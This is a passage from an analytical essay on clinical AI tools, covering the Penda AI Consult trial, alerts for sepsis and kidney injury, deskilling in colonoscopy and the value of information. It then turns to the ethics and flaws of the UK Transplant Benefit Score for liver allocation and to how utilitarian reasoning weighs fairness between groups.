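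A mostly different team then ran a trial to measure what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

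Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment was reasonable because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Still, the estimate calls for some caution because adjustment reversed its direction.

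The adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 20 per 1,000 to 10, but the earlier study gave little reason to expect so large an effect. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of errors of every kind, it would prevent about 13% of the 20 failures, or between two and three per 1,000. The trial was far too small to detect a reduction of that size reliably.

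Six Kenyan family doctors judged the care in a sample of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool (25% to 134%), and the result for diagnosis was similar. Yet the trial found no clear difference in several specific decisions, such as whether a feverish patient got antibiotics or whether an adult got a new diagnosis of high blood pressure. Some of those groups were small, which may explain this, but the tool may also have improved the notes more than the care.

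Real improvements in care can be hard to detect in a primary care clinic. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. Others benefit too late for a short trial to detect. If Njeri had sent the baby home, his heart defect might well have stayed hidden for more than 14 days.

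The trial's reviewers also looked for harm. They checked 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. There were 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the study, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe but add that the trial could not rule out rare serious harms. By a standard rule of thumb, an event that never occurs among *n* patients could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*. With 4,693 patients, that is roughly one in 1,600. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the result is compatible with as many as 250 serious harms a year, even if the reviewers missed nothing.

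### Tools that may have saved lives

Studies of other tools have reported fewer deaths, but most were not randomised. Four of the five tools in the table come from the review of nine tools. The fifth, ePNa, helps emergency doctors diagnose and treat pneumonia.

| Tool | Comparison | Reported effect on deaths (95% interval) | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor, for patients getting worse | 19 hospitals that started at different times | 16% lower risk within 30 days (10% to 22%) | Moderate |
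| TREWS, for sepsis | Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within 3 hours, against the rest | 3.3 points lower in hospital (1.7 to 5.1) | Serious |
| COMPOSER, for sepsis | After launch, against a modelled estimate | 1.9 points lower in hospital (0.3 to 3.5) | Moderate |
| ePNa, for pneumonia | 16 hospitals, before and after a staggered launch | 38% lower odds within 30 days (21% to 51%) | Moderate |
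| Electrocardiogram warning of high death risk | 15,965 patients, randomised | 3.6% against 4.3% within 90 days | Low |

The TREWS comparison is the easiest to doubt. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly because the ward is well staffed or the diagnosis is obvious, and such patients might do better anyway. Hospitals that adopted the Advance Alert Monitor early may already have had better rapid-response teams.

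Nathan Dean and colleagues tested the pneumonia tool in a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of hospitals switched it on at two-month intervals. This design helps separate the tool's effect from seasonal changes and general progress in medicine. McKnight's Senior Living reported that unadjusted mortality fell from 8.6% to 4.8%. Patients also got their first antibiotic sooner, but *Non-antimicrobial interventions in recovery from community-acquired pneumonia in adults* notes that readmissions did not change.

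The size of that effect is a reason for caution. According to *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, the share of patients whose care followed the guidelines rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, or 67 more patients in every 1,000, while the unadjusted death rate fell by 38 per 1,000. If better adherence alone explained the fall in deaths, it would have saved more than half of the patients whose care it changed, which is hard to believe. Faster treatment may explain part of the fall, as may the training, local champions and regular feedback that came with the software, or differences between the patients treated before and after the launch.

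Although it is only one trial in one country, the electrocardiogram trial is the strongest evidence in the table because it randomised individual patients and had deaths as its main outcome. The benefit was mostly among patients the software had classed as high risk, whose risk of death was 31% lower (10% to 47%). Useful warnings would produce this pattern, since they can hardly help patients who never trigger one.

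Counting successful trials can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 randomised trials of medical AI and classes 40 as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. But a trial counted as positive if the AI improved the trial's main outcome, which could be the number of polyps found or a questionnaire score. Twelve trials compared the AI with no treatment or a waiting list. Only 15 tested prediction or decision support, and their results varied with how well the tool fitted into clinicians' work. The review of nine tools rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate for better processes, such as faster antibiotics, and low for better patient outcomes.

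### The kidney alerts

Software that warns doctors about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, shows how unreliable non-randomised results can be. It sends an alert when a patient's creatinine, a waste product in the blood, rises by a set amount. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomised studies had reported better patient outcomes by 2024, while three randomised trials had found less benefit and possible harm.

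In the most worrying of those trials, published in 2021, F. Perry Wilson and colleagues randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals affiliated with Yale University. The NHS summary *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* reports that within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the rest. The relative risk was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those without alerts, according to Physician's Weekly.

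Nobody knows why, but in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson wonders whether doctors gave too much intravenous fluid or whether the alerts distracted them. Chance may also have played a part, because researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find one with a bad result. A later analysis, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024), combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury and more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths.

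The effect of an alert like this depends on what doctors do next, and there may be no treatment that reliably helps. The alert looks almost harmless before anyone tests it because it costs little, it is usually correct about the blood test, and doctors can ignore it.

### Slow effects

Even a well-run trial can end before some effects appear. One possible late effect is deskilling, in which clinicians who rely on a tool get worse at working without it.

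The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (1.6 to 10.5).

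Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, is cautious about this result. The patients before and after differed in sex and use of sedation, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

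A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
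| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also describes its results as reassuring. Deskilling is plausible, but the evidence for it in colonoscopy is now rather weak.

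Even if the Polish result is right, a utilitarian could still favour the tool. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of 8 points. Suppose AI raises doctors' detection rate by 8 points when they use it, but having used it lowers their rate by 6 points when they work without it. They would still find adenomas in more patients overall if they used AI in more than 6/14, or about 43%, of examinations. Detection would therefore rise at a centre with AI in every room but fall at one with a single machine for four rooms.

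Deskilling would also distort trials. If doctors in the comparison group had lost some skill through earlier use of AI, the AI would look better than it was. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this could explain part of the benefit found in earlier studies, though Zhou thinks nobody can tell without knowing which of those doctors had already worked with AI.

Clinicians can also learn from a tool. At Penda, the share of visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, and hardly changed among those without it. The clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out. Korom and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last if Penda switched the tool off.

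### The cost of waiting

Gathering better evidence takes time, and patients who could have benefited go without the tool in the meantime. Rosenqvist, Dustler and Brännmark (2025), in *Health Technologies and Impermissible Delays*, argue that hospitals think too little about this delay. Ethical reviews tend to focus on reasons not to adopt a technology, as if waiting were always safe. They hold that a hospital has a duty to adopt a technology if it has positive expected benefits for patients and there are no sufficiently strong reasons against it. They intend the principle for both utilitarians and their critics.

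One example is a form of breast screening that combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image. In one randomised study it found 48% more cancers than ordinary mammography. Many European clinics already own machines that can do it, but use them only for the ordinary method. Nobody has yet shown that finding the extra cancers saves lives. Some may be tumours that would never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm. Rosenqvist and colleagues reply that the possibility of overdiagnosis is not evidence of it, and that the extra tumours look much like the ones doctors already treat.

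The kidney alerts are a good test of this argument. Before the trials, a hospital could have reasoned that the alerts would probably help and that there was no strong reason against them. But when evidence is weak, the reasons against a tool often go undiscovered. A utilitarian can allow for this by assigning some probability to undiscovered harm, and the record of similar tools is a sensible guide to how high that probability should be. For alerts that help only if doctors change their behaviour, it should not be close to zero.

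Neither side wins in general, because the answer depends on how likely new evidence is to change the decision. Economists call the relevant quantity the value of information. Its upper limit is the value of perfect information:

value of perfect information = (expected result of learning the truth and then choosing) − (expected result of choosing now)

The next table applies this to two invented tools. The figures are treatment failures prevented per 1,000 patients.

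| | Promising tool | Doubtful tool |
|---|---|---|
| If it helps | 5 prevented (80% likely) | 5 prevented (50% likely) |
| If it harms | 2 caused (20% likely) | 4 caused (50% likely) |
| Adopt now | 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 | 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.5 |
| Learn the truth first | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Suppose a network with 400,000 patients a year could learn each tool's true effect by waiting a year before adopting it. For the promising tool, waiting would add 1,440 expected failures during that year and then prevent 160 a year, so it would take nine years to make up for the delay. A language model is unlikely to stay in use for that long. For the doubtful tool, waiting would add 200 expected failures and then prevent 800 a year, making up for the delay in three months. Both tools have a positive expected benefit, but only the promising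 one is worth adopting straight away. A real study gives imperfect information, so its value would be lower.

A hospital can also test the tool while using it. If it gives the tool to a random half of its clinicians, as Penda did, the benefit patients lose while the hospital waits for evidence falls by half. This works best at the start, because once every clinician has the tool, there is nobody left to compare them with.

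The case for continuing to use AI Consult at Penda is fairly strong. The best estimate is a small benefit, the language model costs about 4 cents per patient, and antibiotic costs fell by about 15 cents per patient. More evidence would be hard to get. Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. At the trial's pace, enrolling them would take more than three years, and the result would apply to a model that had been replaced long before. The team decided not to extend the trial. A hospital with better-trained doctors or a different patient population would learn more from a new trial, because Penda's result is a poorer guide to what would happen there.

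### Monitoring after release

A hospital can keep collecting evidence after it launches a tool. Regulators may require some of this monitoring, but a utilitarian would want it anyway, because a tool's effects can change when the staff, patients or software change.

Penda's managers could monitor the model's input, its advice and what the clinician finally wrote, for more than 8,000 model calls a day. They used the share of visits that ended with a red warning still showing to tell whether clinicians were acting on the advice. Staff could also report any safety concern, and a quality team reviewed each report. The team found no case in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm.

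Safety reports work best for unusual events that someone can connect to the tool, such as a dangerous dose. They are poor at detecting a rise in common events. Patients with kidney injury often die, so a doctor at one of the non-teaching hospitals in the Yale trial would have had no reason to blame the alert for any particular death. The difference in death rates was visible only because the trial had a comparison group.

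Tracking the model's accuracy has a different weakness. Suppose a tool predicts a 20% risk of death for a group of patients, and the staff respond so well that only 10% die. The model will appear to overestimate risk. If the hospital retrains it on the new records, the model may learn that such patients have a 10% risk. With an alert threshold of 15%, it would then stop flagging the patients it had been helping. Hospitals should therefore investigate a drop in accuracy before retraining the model.

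The best safeguard is probably to keep a small comparison group. Penda's software has a "shadow mode", in which the model reads the notes and records its advice but shows the clinician nothing. If Penda used this mode for a random tenth of its 400,000 yearly visits and followed up every patient, it could, by a rough calculation, detect a difference of about two failures per 1,000 within a year. Follow-up would be the hard part, since only about 39% of patients answered Penda's routine calls. In shadow-mode visits, clinicians would also still apply what they had learned from the tool, which would make its benefit look smaller. Some patients would go without advice that might have helped them, which raises the question of whether they should have a say.

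The comparison would be most useful when the model changes. AI Consult can switch to a new language model without a redesign. A newer model may well reason better, but it may also give more warnings or phrase them in a way that clinicians ignore. Before a switch, Penda could run the new model silently alongside the old one and have doctors review the cases where the two disagree. That would catch some bad advice, but only live use can show how clinicians respond to the new model's advice.

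## How should benefits be divided between patients?

A sepsis alert for one patient takes little from the others except some of a nurse's time. But giving a donor liver to one adult usually means another has to keep waiting, and some die before the next suitable liver arrives. Since March 2018, the UK's National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked most adults on its waiting list by their Transplant Benefit Score, a prediction of how much longer each would live with the liver than without it.

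### Three ways to rank a waiting list

The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three goals that the health service considered for allocating donor livers. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, which keeps deaths on the waiting list low. Ranking by utility, which transplant doctors define as expected survival after the operation, puts the likeliest long-term survivors first, and they tend to be less ill. Ranking by benefit puts first the patients whose expected survival a transplant would extend the most. Three invented patients show how these goals can conflict.

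| | Years without a transplant | Years with a transplant | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Patient B | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Patient C | 1 | 9 | 8 |

Patient A ranks first by need, B by survival after the operation, and C by benefit. A utilitarian would choose C, other things being equal, because treating C would add the most life.

The UK also chose to allocate livers by benefit. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the body that runs organ donation asked a working group in 2013 to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The group recommended allocation by benefit a year later. In the developers' simulations, a score that combined predicted survival with and without a transplant did better than either prediction alone.

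The score applies only to livers from donors who died after a brain injury, which make up about half the supply. When a donor's heart has stopped, the liver goes to the nearest transplant centre and the doctors there choose the recipient. Patients with sudden liver failure and some other high-priority groups come ahead of everyone the score ranks.

### Why older patients score higher

When a liver becomes available, software combines 21 facts about each patient with seven about the donor. One statistical model estimates how many of the next five years the patient would live with this liver, and another estimates how many without it. The score is the difference in days:

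score = expected days alive within five years with the liver − expected days alive within five years without it

Researchers in Edinburgh tested how age affects the score. They used the ages and blood results of 1,808 people whom the Scottish transplant unit had assessed since 2002, and synthetic data for the other variables. The table gives the median predictions in days.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
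|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The typical older patient scores almost twice as high as the typical younger one. Nearly all of that comes from the top row. The two groups differ by 598 days without a transplant and by only 26 days with one, so about 96% of the gap reflects how soon the model expects people to die on the list. (The scores differ slightly from the subtractions because a median of differences isn't the difference between two medians.)

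The two age groups were equally ill by the usual blood-test measure. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while still too well to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients needed very severe disease to reach the same score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill. The Edinburgh figures suggest that reaching such a score was very hard for younger patients, though perhaps not impossible.

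### What a five-year limit does to the ranking

Suppose a patient would live *L*₀ years without a transplant and *L*₁ years with one, and the calculation stops counting after *T* years. The benefit it records is

min(*L*₁, *T*) − min(*L*₀, *T*)

If two patients would both outlive the limit after a transplant, the first term is *T* for each of them. Their scores can then differ only because of how long they would survive without a transplant, so a score meant to measure benefit ranks them by need.

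In an invented example, a 35-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 25 with one. A 65-year-old would live 1 year without one and 12 with one.

| Period counted | Gain at 35 | Gain at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 10 years | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| 14 years | 14 − 3 = 11 | 12 − 1 = 11 |
| Whole life | 25 − 3 = 22 | 12 − 1 = 11 |

On these figures, the older patient ranks first under any limit shorter than 14 years. Real patients may not differ so sharply. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who received a transplant with people who did not, over a much longer period than five years. Recipients gained 6.43 years at ages 30 to 49 and 6.30 years at 50 to 69. Those aged 18 to 29 gained only 4.93, because many people that age also lived a long time without a transplant. Measuring over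 the longer period therefore removes older patients' advantage but gives younger patients hardly any. These averages also count survival only up to a fixed point, so they miss some of the decades that a young recipient may live. Recipients may also have differed in other ways from people who did not receive a transplant.

A patient group pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote its warning in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a five-year limit underestimates the years a younger patient could gain. The group added that young adults would have to compete directly with everyone else on the list, and that a long wait damages careers and families that have barely begun. The developers used five years because they lacked good data for longer periods, so this is another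 case where the target variable was easier to measure than the outcome that mattered.

### The cancer anomaly

The score had a separate fault that affected patients with liver cancer. If two people were otherwise identical, the software predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. This lowered the predicted benefit of a transplant for patients with cancer, and for most of the first three years they rarely received livers through the score.

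Narayanan and colleagues say the likely cause is that the developers used separate models for patients with and without cancer, each fitted to different records. The cancer patients in those records may have been healthier in other respects. Each model could look sensible by itself, so the fault showed up only when researchers ran the same simulated patient through both. Defenders of the score replied in The Lancet that younger people with cancer often have stable livers, and that their cancer may return after an early transplant. That could be a good reason to make some of them wait, but it doesn't explain why a cancer diagnosis should lengthen anyone's predicted life.

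NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022. Seven months later, it also set one model's weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero. Using one model for all patients would be a more thorough fix, as *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes for allocation elsewhere.

### Did fewer people die?

The main argument for the scheme is that deaths among people waiting for a transplant fell significantly in its first two years, while survival after transplants got no worse. The allocation of donor livers shifted from younger patients to older ones, and death rates on the waiting list became about equal across age groups. Someone who cares about equal risks while waiting could reasonably call that fairer.

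NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, covers a longer period. The table shows what happened to adults within a year of joining the list. The middle column includes people whom doctors removed because they had become too ill.

| Joined the list (years start in March) | Died or removed | Received a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 to 2016/17, before the scheme | 10–11% | 65–71% |
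| 2018/19 | 6% | 74% |
| 2019/20 | 8% | 70% |
| 2020/21 | 12% | 61% |
| 2021/22 | 9% | 59% |
| 2022/23 | 9% | 60% |
| 2023/24 | 8% | 61% |

The 12% figure is from the first year of the pandemic, when the service suspended the score for over three months and several centres closed temporarily. Across all patients, including those who joined in the first half of 2024/25, deaths and removals fell from 10.9% to 8.6%, even though a smaller share of patients received a transplant within the year. This is the result one would hope for from a system that finds the most urgent cases.

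The results two years after registration are less encouraging. Among people who joined from March 2021 onwards, 11% to 13% had died or become too ill, compared with 12% to 14% before the scheme. Some patients who survived the first year seem to have died in the second while still waiting.

Nobody can say how much of the early improvement came from the score, because the UK moved from regional to national sharing on the day it introduced the score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better estimate of need caused most of the improvement. The right comparison would be a national list ranked by need alone, which the UK never tried. Because of the five-year limit, such a list might have produced much the same results.

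### Plans to replace the score

In 2025 a committee reviewed the whole scheme. Seven patient groups contributed a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), which criticised the five-year limit and the failure to account for quality of life. The score counts a year in which a patient is too ill to work as a full year of life. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) is a disease of the bile ducts, usually diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. One patient in the response waited more than three years, had to stop working by the second, and could do little but sleep on the sofa.

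A utilitarian has good reason to side with the patients here. Suppose a younger patient would live 3 of the next 5 years without a transplant, at a quality weight of 0.3, and 4.4 years with one, at 0.8. An older patient would live 0.7 years at 0.3 without a transplant, and 4.4 years at 0.8 with one. The older patient gains 3.7 years and the younger 1.4. In QALYs, the gains are much closer, at 3.3 for the older patient and 2.6 for the younger. Using quality weights would raise the disability objection, although it would also give more priority to patients whose poor health comes from the liver itself, because a transplant can restore that health.

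According to *NLOS*, the September 2025 reply from the charity PSC Support, the committee's draft recommended a need-based score that includes quality of life. The score would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable, and patients would be able to appeal. At the end of that year, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete. Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe were assigned to put it into practice. Rowe was one of the researchers behind the Edinburgh study of age.

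Moving from benefit to need may change the ranking less than it seems to, because the old score already measured mostly need. How age and suffering are treated on the list would probably affect patients more than the new name, even though that name sounds like a retreat from utilitarianism.

### Does prediction make a tool utilitarian?

Narayanan and colleagues argue that predictive logic "bakes in a utilitarian worldview" because total benefit is easy to calculate, while considerations such as desert are hard to quantify. Trivedi's patients, for example, thought it unfair that people born with liver disease should lose out to people whose drinking had caused theirs. No committee wants to decide how many points to deduct for a history of drinking, so the formula leaves it out. It also leaves out the wishes of donors who would like to help someone in their own community.

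A prediction becomes utilitarian only when designers use it to maximise total welfare. The United States and the Eurotransplant countries rank patients with a statistical prediction, the MELD score, but it predicts death without a transplant and puts the sickest first. The UK's old regional system used a similar formula. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* notes that MELD does not account for deaths after the operation, which a utilitarian would have to include. The UK's current scheme departs from maximising total welfare in several places, with its separate tiers for children and emergencies and its five-year limit.

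The claim is more convincing as a description of how committees behave. A single total lets them agree without a long argument about values. Narayanan and colleagues say they don't necessarily oppose utilitarian allocation, but want the public to choose it openly. A utilitarian could agree, since people who distrust the rule may stop donating organs.

It helps to ask which complaints would survive if the software could predict everybody's lifetime welfare perfectly.

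| Complaint about the score | Would perfect predictions remove it? |
|---|---|
| Counting stops after five years | Yes |
| Cancer lengthens predicted survival | Yes |
| Years of misery on the list count in full | Yes |
| People who did nothing to cause their illness get no extra credit | No |
| Donors cannot favour their own region | No |
| The patient who would gain slightly less gets nothing | No |

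The best-documented faults, in the upper half of the table, came from a poor target and a modelling error, and a stricter utilitarian would have objected to them sooner. The lower half also matters. With a perfect lifetime measure, the 65-year-old in the earlier example would rank below the 35-year-old and would have the same complaint about being outranked that younger patients have now.

### Predicting how patients will behave

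A designer who wants the most benefit from each liver has a reason to predict patients' behaviour as well as their biology. A return to heavy drinking is the strongest available predictor of death after a liver transplant. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) compares two patients who are each twice as likely as average to reject the organ in the first year. One has an unfavourable immune system and the other is unlikely to take the medication, but the expected loss is the same.

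They mainly argue that allocation already uses medical predictions, and they find no ethically relevant difference between these and predictions about behaviour. Under UK guidelines, transplant teams should also select patients who are likely to attend follow-up and unlikely to return to harmful drinking. Some behaviour may enter the score indirectly through hepatitis C status, which reflects past drug injection as well as biological risk.

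One objection is that giving someone lower priority for drinking they haven't yet done looks like punishment in advance. Addiction also weakens people's control over what they do. Another objection is that the forecast may be wrong, and a patient who dies waiting cannot disprove it. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues accept that it is hard to justify holding patients responsible for future acts, but they base their argument on outcomes, which doesn't require blaming patients.

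They also surveyed 172 British adults about what should affect who gets a liver.

| Prediction | Share who would use it |
|---|---|
| Better adherence to medication | 78.6% |
| Less alcohol | 76.5% |
| Less crime | 24.7% |
| Greater contribution to society | 21.2% |

The lower two rows, crime and social contribution, are awkward for a utilitarian because both affect other people's welfare. A utilitarian counts everyone's welfare, so has no basic reason to ignore these factors and would need a practical one, such as the unreliability of the forecasts or the damage to trust if doctors started grading people's usefulness. Most respondents seem to want the most *medical* benefit from a liver, which is a narrower aim than maximizing everyone's welfare.

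In another part of the survey, 69.8% accepted lower priority for a patient who was unlikely to take the medication, but 91.9% accepted it when the prediction had nothing to do with behaviour. The sample is small, but it suggests that many people see a difference between the two patients. The difference also matters on utilitarian grounds, because a nurse can help someone keep taking tablets, but this kind of support cannot prevent a liver rejection that is unrelated to behaviour. A tool that predicts poor adherence should therefore prompt an offer of support before it lowers a patient's place in the queue.

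### The separateness of persons

A person may sensibly accept a painful operation for ten good years afterwards, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were such a person, and that utilitarianism therefore "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The 65-year-old who dies on the waiting list gets none of the 22 years that somebody else gains from the liver, so the higher total doesn't compensate that patient for dying.

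Utilitarians reply that they do notice the difference between people, since they count each one, and that somebody loses under any rule when there is one liver and two patients. Rawls objects that the larger total is not enough by itself to justify the choice to the person who loses, but this doesn't settle who should get the liver.

The economist John Harsanyi offered a utilitarian justification for favouring some patients over others. He argued that people who did not know which patient they would be, and had an equal chance of being any of them, would choose the rule with the highest expected welfare. This argument is fairly persuasive for age, because everyone who lives long enough is young first and old later, so a rule that favours younger patients can improve everyone's prospects over a whole life. It is less persuasive for a disease that people are born with, because the actual individuals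 never had the same odds of having it.

### Extra weight for the worse off

One response keeps the sum but changes what goes into it. On the view that Derek Parfit called prioritarianism, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A designer can multiply each patient's gain by a weight:

weighted benefit = priority weight × gain

When NICE decides which treatments to fund, it already does something like this by multiplying QALYs gained in severe illness by 1.2 or 1.7. Applied to the lifetime figures above, the larger weight would raise the 65-year-old's gain from 11 years to 18.7, still less than the younger patient's 22. Only a weight above 2 would put the 65-year-old first. By choosing a weight, a committee has to state how much total benefit it would give up to help the worse off.

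The committee would also have to decide which patient is worse off. The 65-year-old is closer to death, but the 35-year-old has had thirty fewer years of life and will die younger without the liver. Two prioritarians can therefore disagree about who should receive it, depending on whether they give priority to the sickest or to those who have lived least.

Children's heart transplants are a current example. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority when a suitable adult heart becomes available (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). Under the old rules, children came behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older, and doctors and families complained that children waited five times as long. Many utilitarians would support the change because a child may gain more years.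 Prioritarians would add that a child who dies has had very little life.

### Minimum guarantees

Designers can also set aside a share of organs. The UK liver scheme randomly selects about 10% of the livers that reach its main adult list for patients with "variant syndromes", conditions such as unbearable itching that can ruin a patient's life but are unlikely to be fatal soon. A survival score would rank these patients low, so the scheme ranks them by waiting time.

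Designers can estimate how much total benefit is lost by guaranteeing a group a share of treatment. Suppose 500 liver transplants a year give patients an average of 8 more years of life each, and a new rule reserves 25 of the livers for a group that gains an average of 6. Each year, the rule reduces the total gain by 25 × 2 = 50 years of life. If patients in that group suffer badly while waiting, the loss might be smaller, or zero, when measured in QALYs.

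Regions can also need guarantees when they merge their waiting lists, a change that Okada (2026) models in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*. Pooling wastes fewer organs, because a liver that no local patient can use may suit someone farther away. But a policy that treats all patients alike can take so many organs from a region with plenty of donors that its own patients are worse off than without pooling.

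Suppose, using invented figures, that two regions have the same number of patients. Working separately, the north manages 90 transplants a year and the south 45. Pooling raises the total from 135 to 146. Equal treatment gives each region 73, so the north loses 17. If the rules guarantee the north its original 90, the south still gets 56, which is 11 more than before. Okada proposes a procedure for finding the best policy within such limits. Patients in the south could fairly ask why they should have a worse chance than people a few hours away. The guarantee may still be justified on utilitarian grounds, because a region that expects to lose can refuse to join, and the extra 11 transplants would then not happen.

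### Fairness between groups

To correct the bias against younger patients, Narayanan and colleagues suggest using better data or adding a constraint that keeps the ages of recipients close to what society thinks is right. They like the option of dropping age from the formula less. Removing a sensitive input often fails to remove the bias, and if older patients do die sooner on the waiting list, a formula without age will miss some of them.

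A rule that limits differences between groups has to specify which measure should be equal. Under the UK scheme, death rates on the waiting list became similar across ages while more of the livers went to older patients. Requiring equal transplant rates could make death rates unequal again. Usually no policy can equalise every measure at once, because the groups start with different risks.

For tools that raise alerts, net benefit can be used to measure what each group loses under a fairness rule. In the next example, two groups of 1,000 people use the same model, and its predicted risks are accurate for both.

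| Predicted risk | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 800 |
| 15% | 400 | 160 |
| 30% | 200 | 40 |

Doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, so a false alert is assumed to do one-ninth as much harm as a true alert does good. Net benefit is the number of true alerts minus one-ninth of the number of false alerts, per 1,000 people. The tool catches 86% of the cases in group A but only 47% in group B, which looks unfair. There are two obvious ways to narrow the gap.

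| Policy | Cases caught, A | Cases caught, B | Net benefit, A | Net benefit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 10% threshold | 86% | 47% | 66.7 | 17.8 |
| Treat only A's 30% patients | 43% | 47% | 44.4 | 17.8 |
| Treat everyone in B | 86% | 100% | 66.7 | −26.7 |

Raising the threshold for group A hurts that group without helping B. Philosophers call this levelling down, and prioritarians reject it as firmly as utilitarians do. Treating everyone in B harms the people the rule was meant to help, because most of them are at low risk. The original gap arose because fewer people in B have a risk high enough to make treatment worthwhile.

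In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2022), Stephen Pfohl and colleagues found a similar pattern in real patient records. They built models of ten-year cardiovascular risk to guide statin use, and trained some of them to reduce differences between groups. Those models typically gave no group more net benefit than an ordinary model with accurate risk estimates and a sensible threshold. The finding depends on the records measuring the outcome equally well for everyone. It does not apply to the American algorithm that predicted cost, because Black patients' costs understated their illness.

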